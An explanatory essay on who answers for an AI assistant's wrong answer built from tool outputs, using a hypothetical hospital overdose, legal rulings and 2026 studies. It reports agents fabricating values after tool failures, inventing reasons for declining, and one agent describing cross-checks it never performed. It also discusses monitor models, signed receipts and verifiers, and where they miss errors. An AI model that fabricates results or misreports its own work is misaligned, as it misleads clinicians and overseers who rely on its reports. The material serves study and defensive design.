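The best-known ruling on a deployer, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), involved a small sum. A customer whose grandmother had died asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket, even after travelling, but the airline's policy did not allow this. The answer included a link to the correct policy, but the customer relied on the answer.

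Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal also found that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong. The award was about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

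The decision does not bind other courts, but it suggests that a deployer cannot defend a wrong answer to a customer by pointing out that it linked to the correct source. A court would probably expect more checking from a pharmacist than from a bereaved traveller. The patient, however, is in the traveller's position or a worse one, because the patient never saw the link.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on deployers of "high-risk" systems before anyone comes to harm. These systems include those that assess people for jobs or credit and some that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 14 requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and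 overlook evidence against it.

Article 26 covers the deployer's side. In the European Commission's *Article 26*, the published text of these duties, a deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant to the system's purpose;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk;
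- keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

A hospital that let its AI assistant answer from patient scores, however old those scores were, would have trouble meeting the duty on input data. The text does not mention time to check, though "the necessary support" can reasonably include it.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted its first substantive amendment to the Act, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems without changing the wording of Articles 14 and 26. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the deployer duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The later date would apply to the hospital's assistant if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The Act's transparency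 duties for providers and deployers, under Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026, as Angene (2026) explains in *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*. One of them is that people must be able to tell they are dealing with an AI system, but this would not have told the pharmacist how old the score was.

### Providers of models and tools

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule would apply to a hospital that used the system as well as to the company that supplied the model.

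The law creates no new ground for suing, so a claimant still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others. A builder could not argue that the assistant decided by itself, but it could argue that the hospital never set a maximum age for scores.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the company was at fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It counts software as a product, including AI systems, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage such as an injury, and that the defect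 caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Several of its rules would help the hospital's patient. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the logs. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume that defect or link unless the company shows otherwise. A company cannot use contract terms to avoid liability to the injured person. A third party's mistake does not reduce the company's liability either, even if it contributed to the harm. The builder of the records tool could not pay the patient less by arguing that the pharmacist should have checked the date, though national law might let it recover part of the money from the hospital.

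The hardest question is what counts as the product. The directive's recitals exclude information as such, including the content of a laboratory record or a web page, but not the software that retrieves it. A sentence that a model composes from retrieved records doesn't clearly fit either category. A company will call a wrong sentence bad information, while a patient will call it a malfunction of a program whose job was to produce correct sentences. The patient's reading seems better where the supplier sold the software for that job, but courts will have to settle it. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal on fault-based claims, so national law still governs whether the pharmacist or the hospital was negligent.

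The AI Act also places duties on suppliers before any harm occurs. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models or tools must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Hospitals struggle to get such terms by themselves. A hospital that turns a general assistant into a high-risk system can also legally become its provider and take on a provider's duties. The amended article then requires the original company to cooperate, for example by disclosing known limitations and failure modes. The company has no such obligation if it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one, which it can do with one sentence in its documentation. These rules follow the same postponed timetable.

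### Whether a clinician can review the basis

The law that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies to clinical software makes the signer's ability to check a question about design. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, and so escapes the FDA's regulation of devices. It must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
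2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that he or she need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. To meet the fourth, the agency recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations and what evidence supports the method. The software should also show the patient information behind a recommendation and point out anything missing or unexpected. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review.

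The pharmacist's AI assistant would fail this test because "the full dose is fine" does not give the basis for the advice. An answer that included the score of 34, the date of the sample and the rule about scores below 30 would come much closer to passing. Software that fails is not illegal, but it may count as a medical device and need FDA review.

The test's weakness is that it concerns what the software enables a professional to do, and people often don't use the means they have. Ding and colleagues' participants, for example, left citations unopened. Software that passes the test also falls outside the FDA's oversight, which is where the clinician's own review matters most. Even so, the condition is a good one for hospitals in any country to write into their contracts, because a clinician can't review an answer without seeing its basis.

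### The overdose in court

If the patient sues everyone, the rules that apply depend on where the hospital is, and courts have not yet decided a case quite like this one. The table lists what each party might argue if it could rely on the rules above.

| Party | Claim against it | Likely reply | How the reply fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Approved the full dose without looking up the date of the score | The answer showed no date and there was no time to look | The lawyers' cases gave little weight to lack of time, but a negligence court can consider working conditions |
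| Hospital | Put into use an assistant that answered from scores of any age | It told pharmacists to verify every answer | Weak if pharmacists had no time to do so, and Air Canada's link to the right policy did not save the airline |
| Builder of the records tool | Returned an old score with the status "ok" | The score was correct, and others should have checked its age | Under the EU directive, the others' omissions do not reduce what it owes the patient |
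| Assistant's provider | The model treated an old score as proof that the dose was safe today | The model did this by itself, and nobody could have foreseen it | California bars the first half of the reply and allows the second |

The laboratory has the easiest defence, because it stored the correct score for the day of the test. The hospital, as the employer, will probably pay for the pharmacist's negligence as well as its own.

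### Why the signer, and when that is unfair

Courts have good reasons to start with the person who signs. Everyone knows beforehand who that is, and a judge need not work out which program introduced the error. This matters because the lawyers' cases rarely identify the AI tool. In *Whiting*, the court never learned how the fake citations arose but could still decide who was responsible for them. The signer is also the last person who can stop the document, so a penalty gives that person a reason to check it.

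It is less clear how well the incentive works. Bush thought the continuous stream of cases proved that smaller fines were inadequate. According to the ABA Journal's *Appeals court imposes higher sanction on attorney*, an Illinois appeals court that fined a lawyer $1,500 for each false citation and quotation reasoned that fines must increase until they have a significant deterrent effect. Both may be right, but a rising number of cases is poor evidence of whether fines deter lawyers when the number of AI-assisted filings is unknown.

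The main objection to holding signers responsible is that they may be unable to check the information. Feldman made this argument and deserved to lose, because he could have gone to a library. Lawyers are also better placed than most signers. Published rulings are public and don't change, lawyers in private practice can turn down work, and their opponents have a strong reason to look for mistakes. An employed pharmacist may have no access to the original record and little control over the pace of work, and no opponent is paid to look for errors before the patient takes the drug. The pharmacist also could not have looked up the true score of 27, which was not in any record until somebody took more blood. Fining the pharmacist would not change the code that returned the old score.

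Rule 11 suggests a way to keep the advantages of the signer's duty without this unfairness. It requires an inquiry that is "reasonable under the circumstances", which allows for differences in time and resources, but *Park* added a minimum that applies in all circumstances. A hospital could similarly require the pharmacist to see the score and its date before approving a dose. Whether the pharmacist should check anything further would depend on the patient and the time available. The minimum would be fair only if the hospital makes the assistant show the score and date in every answer, or gives the pharmacist access to the laboratory record and time to open it.

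## Setting how the AI system uses and reports tool outputs

If the hospital wants every answer to show the score and its date, it has to write that into the assistant's instructions. Those instructions add to the model's training, in which its developer has already tried to teach it how to handle tool outputs.

### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should follow instructions from Anthropic, the organisations that build products on Claude and the users of those products. Anthropic classes search results, documents and tool outputs separately as "conversational inputs", and Claude should judge how reliable each one is. It might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but it should be sceptical of a low-quality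 website. If an input contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information, not as commands. When a user shares an email containing an instruction, for instance, Claude should notice the instruction but act on what the user wants. The same rule applies to a report from another copy of Claude that did part of the work.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source, starting with OpenAI's fixed rules, followed in order by its system messages, developers, users, and default guidelines. Tool messages rank below all of these, under the heading "No Authority", along with quoted text and the model's own earlier messages. The model should ignore any instruction it finds there unless someone higher up has delegated authority to it, as a user does by asking the assistant to follow the steps on a web page. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a model may also sometimes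 treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority if this fits what the user intends and avoids unintended side effects. The notes on the 18 August 2026 update list new guidance on false premises and on being clear about capabilities and limits, but no change to the rank of tool messages.

Both companies present these rules as goals. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and OpenAI warns that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

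### Authority to instruct and weight as evidence

Tool outputs have "no authority", but the model can still treat them as evidence. Suppose a records tool returns a patient's kidney score along with an old scanned referral letter containing the line "always give this patient the full dose". The assistant should not obey that line, although it may be worth mentioning to the pharmacist as evidence of what a doctor once wanted. The answer should rest on the score of 34, which is much better evidence about the patient's kidneys than anything the model learned in training.

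The hospital's own instructions, by contrast, have authority over what the assistant does but are not evidence of this patient's score.

Ranking instructions protects users against commands hidden in a web page or document, but it does little against a wrong or outdated number, because a number is not a command. A model could therefore follow both companies' rules about instructions perfectly and still tell the pharmacist that the full dose is fine. Avoiding that mistake depends on how the model judges reliability, and the developers offer only general guidance on this. OpenAI lists incorrect medication dosages as an example of an execution error, a mistake by a model that has understood its task. Its suggested precautions include expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions, and a model that says only that the full dose is fine does neither.

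### When a tool returns a plausible error

Three studies from 2026 tested how models handle bad tool outputs. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) put false information into the outputs of three tools and counted how often it reached the final answer. They tested 14 models, ranging from small open models to lighter versions of commercial ones, such as GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

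In the largest test, the models answered 418 factual questions with a web search, but another AI model first rewrote the search results to support a false answer. The false answer was a plausible error, an invented name or value, or something unrelated. For Germany's chancellor, for example, the results gave the former chancellor Olaf Scholz, the invented name "Teslan Fengrave" or "11". Among runs in which a tool output contained the false answer, the adoption rate is the share in which the model repeated it. It averaged 68.0% for plausible errors, 36.9% for invented answers and 12.6% for unrelated ones.

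A high adoption rate is not always a fault. People give a model a search tool because its memory is incomplete and out of date, and a model with no other information should use what it finds. Yang and colleagues therefore also calculated an override rate, using only questions that the model had answered correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts. For plausible search errors, it was still 56.4%. Even this could be reasonable for a question about who holds an office, since the officeholder may have changed after the model's training. But the rate also stayed above half for facts that never change. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to the monkey Albert II after receiving the corrupted results.

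The other two tools were an AI system that summarised documents and a program that ran calculations. Models adopted plausible errors from the summaries 40.1% of the time and from the calculations 35.5% of the time. The four GPT models could solve 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but on the problems they could solve, they reported the corrupted number at least about half the time.

Across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false content warned the user about it. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which warned in about half of such search answers, the figure was 1.5%. Yet some models had spotted the problem. Two Qwen models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users who see only the final answer don't see that reasoning. When these models went on to adopt a wrong calculation, they had mentioned a conflict in their reasoning 88% and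 96% of the time and had written down the correct value 73% and 64% of the time.

### When a tool fails silently

A tool can also return no answer. In a silent tool failure, the call reports success but returns nothing usable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, wrote 1,024 requests for exact values, such as a bank balance or a patient's latest haemoglobin value, from invented systems. The model had to call a tool, which failed on every attempt. The correct response was to report that the tool had not supplied the value.

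Most of the study used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the replies. A reply counted as dishonest if it presented a value that the tool output could not support, or if it declined for a made-up reason, such as a lack of permission. The main analysis covers the 688 requests that the tool could answer, according to its description. When the model had a typical instruction to base answers on the value the tool returned, 14.10% of its replies were dishonest. The rate depended heavily on how the tool had failed.

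| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A time-out | error | 0.0% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Unreadable text in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the field needed | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |

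The 45.3% includes replies that passed on the placeholder as if it were the answer, so it is not the rate at which the model invented numbers. A pharmacist would probably notice "[REDACTED]" in place of a kidney score. Across the table, the model told the user when the tool reported an error, but often behaved as if it had an answer when the tool reported "ok". Under the study's definitions, only one of 5,111 replies gave a value with a caveat.

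Deployers often build assistants on agent frameworks, ready-made software that comes with its own instructions to the model. Sethi and colleagues read the instructions in nine frameworks and found that none covered what the model should do when a tool fails. With the instructions from one of them, CrewAI, 24.67% of replies were dishonest. A hospital that buys such a framework has to write its own instructions for tool failures.

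### When the fault is one step in a longer task

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave AI agents 30 tasks that each needed two to seven tool calls on real files, databases and a small web server, then made one of the calls fail. Each task had another route to the right answer, so an agent could recover, report that it could not finish, or assert something wrong. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

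In 2,100 runs with a fault, the agents gave a correct answer 45.6% of the time and admitted failure or gave no result 37.1% of the time. In the remaining 17.3%, they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The most dangerous fault was an output with part of the data missing, which led to such answers in 38.3% of runs. One agent received only half of the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. When the system denied access to a file, the agents admitted failure 78.1% of the time and fabricated an answer 15.3% of the time.

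To test whether the returned content made the difference, Kaynar and colleagues changed only the output, keeping the tool and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it returned a plain refusal. In 91% of runs with partial or garbled output, agents repeated the call no more than once.

Missing data had very different effects in the last two studies. A response cut off before the value was the least harmful silent failure for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while missing rows were the worst fault for the agents. This is probably because a missing value leaves a visible gap, whereas half a list looks like a complete, shorter list. Likewise, a hospital assistant that fetches one kidney score may notice that it is missing, but one that looks for a trend over six months may not notice that three of the results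 are missing.

The studies also differ on errors that the tool reports openly. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a dishonest reply after at most 1.2% of them, whichever instructions it had, while the agents fabricated an answer after 6% to 15%, depending on the error. The agents may have done so more often because they had other material to work with and a longer task to finish. An error message is therefore a good safeguard for a single lookup but a weaker one for a long task.

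### Remedies the studies tested

The measures below differ from study to study, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Remedy | Models | What it reduced | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to verify conflicting outputs with further tool calls (Yang and colleagues) | Six of the 14 | Adoption of plausible search errors | 75.4% | 70.0% |
| "Low" reliability label on search results (Yang and colleagues) | The same six | Adoption of plausible search errors | 75.4% | 70.3% |
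| Required line on whether retrieval succeeded (Sethi and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Dishonest replies after a tool failure | 14.10% | 0.87% |
| Instruction never to fabricate a value (Kaynar and colleagues) | The four agents | Wrong answers stated as fact | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Monitor that sends corrections (Kaynar and colleagues) | The four agents | Wrong answers stated as fact | 17.3% | 10.8% |

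The instruction to verify helped more with calculations, where adoption of false results fell from 40.2% to 30.4%. A model can redo a sum, but in the search test each question had one fixed false answer, so another search could return the same error. Verification needs a second source that doesn't share the first one's mistake. The instruction didn't reduce accuracy with correct search results, which stayed at 94.2%. An instruction to compare tool outputs with the model's own knowledge lowered adoption of false search results further, to 67.6%, but it also made the models doubt correct results, and accuracy with those fell to 90.9%.

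Reliability labels had little effect. The six models adopted false results 70.3% of the time when the software marked them "Low" and 74.9% of the time when it marked them "High". Naming the source, such as Reuters or Reddit, also changed little. Yang and colleagues tried several ways of retraining models. The best lowered one model's adoption of false results by 4.7 percentage points, but it also lowered the model's accuracy with correct results by 1.7 points.

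The required status line worked far better, though on a different problem. Before answering, the model had to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, and the instruction listed the outputs that count as failure, such as an empty result or unreadable text. Of the 688 replies, 92 improved and one got worse. Simply telling the model to check the output left 6.54% of replies dishonest. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. The line also lowered the rate of dishonest replies under the instructions of three agent frameworks, including CrewAI, where it fell from 28.29% to 6.09%.

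Ordinary software can also read the line. When the model wrote FAILED, the rest of the reply was an honest report more than 99% of the time. Replies without the line contained fabrications nearly half the time, so the hospital's software could hold back any answer without an OK.

A hospital would need to fill two gaps before relying on this. Every tool output in the benchmark was unusable, so the results don't show how often a model would write FAILED above a usable score. The list of failures also doesn't mention old data, so a model could read "34, nine days ago" as usable and write OK. The hospital would have to add scores older than its limit to the list.

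Taking this judgement away from the model would be safer still. A few lines of code can make the records tool return an error instead of "ok" when the score has no date or is too old. Sethi and colleagues suggest making silent failures explicit in this way but have not tested it. Based on their figures, it is the most promising remedy for a single lookup.

### A monitor, and what it would miss

The monitor is a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that watches the agent. After an error appears, it reviews each step and can send a correction, for example when the agent keeps repeating a call that will never succeed. Before the final answer goes out, a program extracts its main values and sends the answer back if none of them appears in any tool output. If the answer is a sum, an average or a count, the program recalculates it from the rows the agent received. The second model then checks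 whether the agent has answered a different question from the one the user asked. The agent can revise its answer once, so a false alarm doesn't necessarily ruin a correct answer.

An earlier version only asked the second model whether the answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. The final version raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%, although for Claude Haiku 4.5 that share fell by 5.7 points while fabrications fell by 6.9 points.

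It helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Such cases produce no error message, and the monitor never stepped in during 224 of 324 runs. It would have missed the hospital's overdose for the same reason, because the records tool reported "ok" and nothing would have triggered a review of the steps. "The full dose is fine" contains no number, so the program would have requested one, found 34 in the tool output and accepted the answer. A useful check for this hospital therefore has to include the date.

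In the same study, instructing agents never to fabricate reduced fabrication after open errors but not with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent can't report a problem it hasn't noticed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from reasoning in text before they acted, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. A deployer that turns reasoning off to save time or money should test how the agent then handles tool failures as well as ordinary questions.

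### Telling the model which record to use

Hospitals often hold the same fact in several places. A kidney score may be in the laboratory record, a discharge summary and a note the assistant itself wrote earlier. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, using a program that simulates the chemistry of water. The program saved its official report to a file, and agents could also request an extra file, which they designed themselves, that gave the same results with more digits.

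GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left the official report unopened in 42% to 60% of runs and usually answered from their own file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left it unopened in only about a tenth of runs. In one case the report listed an acidity of 2.751, while the agent's file listed 2.75065. The agent truncated this to 2.750, which was one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. Telling the agents to round correctly did not help. When they were told that the report was authoritative, they opened it, and once they had seen the correct value they answered correctly about 99% of the time.

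Here "authoritative" refers to evidence, since the report contained no orders for the agents. The hospital's instructions should use the word in the same sense and name the laboratory record as the source for kidney scores. The chief pharmacist is the obvious person to maintain that sentence, since they already keep the dose rule in line with the assistant's instructions.

### How far the results carry to stronger models

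Yang and colleagues repeated the search test on some of the questions with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four adopted plausible errors about half the time. On questions they had answered correctly without a tool, they did so 33.3% to 40.0% of the time, which is lower than the 56.4% average for the original 14 models but still high.

The evidence on silent failure is more limited. Sethi and colleagues checked three more models, all small or openly available, and found that they also fabricated more when told to rely on the tool's value. The smaller models did worse, which suggests that more capable models have less of this problem. In the multi-step tasks, DeepSeek-V4 did best overall, fabricating 5.5% of its answers, but it fabricated 27.2% with partial data. A model's success rate doesn't reliably show how it reports failure, since Claude Haiku 4.5 completed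 nearly as many tasks correctly as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often.

None of the studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which would probably do better. But even a very good model cannot determine how old a score is if the tool leaves out the date.

A hospital can test its own assistant with a fixed set of questions that it reruns after each change. These should include scores that are old, missing, hidden or assigned to the wrong patient. Showing that failures are rare takes many tests. If 300 independent tests produce no dishonest answer, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. With 86 tests, the number behind each row of the table on silent failures, the same result shows only that the rate is probably below about 3.5%. Questions that differ only in the patient's name provide less evidence, because the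 assistant may pass or fail them all together.

### Good and bad answers

In the hospital case the assistant wrote:

> The full dose is fine.

An answer with more detail could be just as bad:

> The patient's kidney score is 34, which is above the limit of 30, so the full dose is fine.

This looks as if someone has checked it, and each number in it matches a record. But it presents an old score as the present one, and the pharmacist has no reason to ask about the date. A link to the laboratory record would not fix the sentence, because most readers don't open links. A good answer would be:

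> I can't confirm the full dose for today. The latest kidney score in the laboratory record is 34, from a sample taken nine days ago. The hospital's rule is to halve the dose if the score is below 30. I found no newer result, and the score may have fallen since then. I recommend ordering a new test before approving the full dose.

The answer opens with the main point, that the assistant cannot approve the dose. It then gives the score, its date and the rule, so the pharmacist can check the reasoning and disagree with it. The answer takes about 20 seconds to read. The hospital's software, rather than the assistant, should add the link to the record, so that a link appears only if the query ran.

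Other tool outputs call for other answers.

| The records tool returns | Bad answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with the status "ok" | "The patient has no kidney problems on record, so the full dose is fine." | "I couldn't get a kidney score. The records tool reported success but returned no value. The patient may still have had a test, so please look in the laboratory system." |
| "[REDACTED]", with the status "ok" | "I'm not allowed to see laboratory results." | "The records tool returned the word 'REDACTED' instead of a score. I don't know why. Please open the laboratory record." |
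| A time-out | "The score was 34 last time, so the full dose should be fine." | "The records tool did not respond, so I have no score to base an answer on." |
| 34 from the laboratory and 52 from a scanned letter | "The score is 52." | "The laboratory record has 34 and a scanned letter has 52. The hospital's instructions are to use the laboratory record. Please check the dates of both." |

The bad answer in the second row declines for a made-up reason. The patient gets no wrong dose from it, but the pharmacist would waste time asking for permission that the assistant already has, and nobody would tell the builder that the tool was hiding scores.

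### Whether the assistant should own an error or blame the tool

Suppose the patient falls ill, and the pharmacist asks the assistant why it said the full dose was fine. The assistant could reply, "The records tool gave me an old score." This is true, but it leaves out that the assistant drew a conclusion about today from a score nine days old. The assistant could instead say, "I'm sorry, that was my mistake. I'll be more careful." This sounds more honourable, but it hides the tool's part in the error. The builder would not learn of the fault, and the next day the tool would return an old score for another patient with the status "ok". The assistant also can't keep its promise, because a model does not normally learn from one conversation to the next. Only a change to the tool, the instructions or the model would make the next answer different.

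An accurate reply covers both parts:

> I was wrong to say that the full dose was fine. The records tool returned a score of 34 with the status "ok". The output included the sample date, nine days earlier, but I did not mention it or take it into account. The tool returns scores of any age without a warning, so this could happen again.

If the output had contained no date, the third sentence would need to read "The output did not include a sample date, and I did not ask for one." Sometimes the tool has no part in the error. If the assistant had requested the wrong patient's score, the tool would have returned the score it was asked for, and blaming the tool would be inaccurate.

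When it talks to the patient, the hospital should answer for the whole system and not blame the builder, much as the tribunal in the Air Canada case held the airline responsible for everything on its website. One could argue that the assistant should likewise always take the blame, because the pharmacist sees one system and should not have to care which part failed. But the people in the hospital who repair the system need to know which part failed, and an apology that doesn't identify it doesn't help them.

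An assistant can take responsibility for an error only by stating its own part accurately. It cannot bear consequences, so saying "I take full responsibility" could mislead the pharmacist into thinking that somebody has dealt with the matter.

The assistant's account of its own error can be wrong in the same ways as its other answers. Sethi and colleagues saw replies that correctly reported a failed retrieval but gave a false explanation for it. The hospital should therefore instruct the assistant to copy the tool output word for word into any account of an error, so that anyone can compare it with the log.

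## Checking sources

Anyone at the hospital can compare an answer with the log of what the tools returned, but a match shows only that the assistant copied the tool output correctly. Someone also has to check whether the source behind the output exists, supports the claim, suits the decision and adds anything to the other sources. The order matters because a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim.

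| Check | What a pass shows | What it can't show | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the tool call happen? | The software ran this query and got this output | Whether the output is right or complete | Software |
| Does the source exist? | Somebody published or stored this document | Whether it has anything to do with the claim | Software, with a person for anything it can't find |
| Does the passage support the claim? | The source states what the answer attributes to it | Whether the source is right | Software for numbers and quotations, a person who knows the field for meaning |
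| Is the source fit for this use? | A professional could reasonably rely on it here | Whether it contains a mistake | A person who knows the field |
| Are two sources independent? | The second source adds evidence | Whether either is right | Software to find copies, a person to trace their origin |

The kidney score passes every check that applies. The assistant queried the records tool, the laboratory record exists and contains a score of 34 for this patient, and the laboratory is the right source. These checks do not establish whether the nine-day-old score is still current or what anyone may conclude from it.

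### Did the tool call happen?

AI agents sometimes describe work they have not done. In one example from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent reported cross-checking its results against a catalogue of 30 passages from one text and 14 from another, but its code contained no such catalogue. An AI grader gave the report full marks without comparing it with the code.

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes a system called NabaOS that makes this comparison automatic. In the hospital it would work like this:

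1. The pharmacist asks a question, and the model requests the patient's kidney score.
2. The hospital's software runs the query and writes a receipt. This holds the tool's name, the time, the number of results and the main facts in the output, here the score of 34. It also holds a hash of the request and another of the output. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if anybody alters the text.
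3. The software signs the receipt with a code computed from its contents and a secret key. The model never sees the key, so it can't forge a receipt.
4. The model receives the output and the receipt's identifier. It writes its answer and labels each claim as a direct result, an inference, a statement from an outside source, a report that nothing turned up, or a claim without evidence.
5. A checking program looks up the receipts, verifies their signatures and compares them with the claims. "The score is 43" fails, because the receipt records 34. "The patient has no kidney score" fails too, because the receipt records one result. For an inference, the program checks only that the facts behind it are in the receipt.
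6. The pharmacist sees the answer with a trust level, from "Fully Verified" down to "Ungrounded".

Basu tested the system on 1,800 sample responses in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false reports that nothing turned up, 89.1% of wrong facts and 87.6% of wrong counts. It did less well with inferences presented as facts (82.3%) and sources the agent had never fetched (78.4%). It wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses and took less than 15 milliseconds. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six kinds of error, which were equally common, average 87%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones.

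The system depends partly on the model labelling its own claims, which models did in about 85% to 92% of cases. If the labels are missing, the program treats the whole response as ungrounded. The checks for invented calls and wrong counts don't need the labels.

A receipt stays valid even when the data behind it are wrong. If the laboratory had filed another patient's score under this patient's name, the query would still have run, the signature would be genuine and the answer would match the receipt. Basu acknowledges this limit. Of the claims marked "Fully Verified", 98.7% were correct, and most of the rest were wrong because the tool output was wrong. The 1.3% error rate depends on how often the test data contained such errors, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how often its own tools return bad data.

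### When a tool misdescribes its own result

A tool's wrapper can also misdescribe correct data to the model. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied an AI research assistant for a historical archive at the Pilsudski Institute in New York. One tool returned at most 20 documents per search. For 1920, its output began "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive held 4,772 matches. The model could not detect the error, and a receipt would also have recorded 20 results.

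Jeffries found three other faults of this kind. A search tool reported that it had searched the full text when it had read only the first million characters. A draft of the same tool gave an estimated page number as if it were exact. The system used similar numbers for documents and scanned pages, and an agent once cited a document's number as a scan number, so the citation led to a real scan of something else.

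To measure the effect, Jeffries wrote 40 test cases, each with a misleading wording of a tool result and a second wording that stated what was missing. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every case five times with each wording. The table covers the 32 cases that Jeffries had not used to adjust the grading, and gives the share of answers containing a claim that the evidence ruled out or could not support.

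| Fault in the tool output | Misleading wording | Clear wording |
|---|---|---|
| A partial search described as complete | 100% | 8% |
| A shortened list described as the whole list | 62% | 0% |
| An estimate given as exact | 100% | 20% |
| A document number that looks like a scan number | 100% | 94% |

Jeffries also wrote a false answer for each case and asked three AI verifiers whether the tool output supported it. For the first three faults, the verifiers accepted all 90 false answers with the misleading wording and rejected all 90 with the clear wording. The answers were identical, so the difference must come from the wrapper's text, and a verifier that reads the same output as the agent can be misled in the same way.

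Jeffries gave verifiers 46 false answers that agents had written, along with the missing facts. When asked whether the answers were supported, the verifiers still accepted 61% of them. They rejected all 46 only when they had the missing facts and were asked whether each answer was correct. A hospital that buys a verifier should therefore ask which records it can open and what it is asked to judge.

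Jeffries chose these cases because the faults were already known, so the percentages don't show how common such faults are. The agents also saw only one output and could not search again. The clear wording included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, so adding the missing facts alone might have helped less.

The tool should state what it searched, whether it cut the list short and which values are estimates. Clearer labels barely reduced the confusion between document numbers and scan numbers, so the software has to reject a document number where a scan number belongs. Faults like these don't show in the output, so someone who can read the code has to look for them. Jeffries gave coding agents a short prompt for this job, and they found 12 more faults in the archive's system. Agents using the prompt also found misleading outputs in OpenClaw and Hermes, two widely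 used open-source agent systems. The builder of the hospital's records tool could run the same kind of audit before each release.

### Does the source exist?

Software can look up a court case, a web address or the identifier of a scientific paper in seconds, but it makes mistakes when it treats a failed lookup as proof that the source is invented. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) audited 4,863 citations from three AI agents that answered biomedical research questions. The first pass overcounted invented sources more than tenfold because a database temporarily refused requests and the program recorded the papers as missing.

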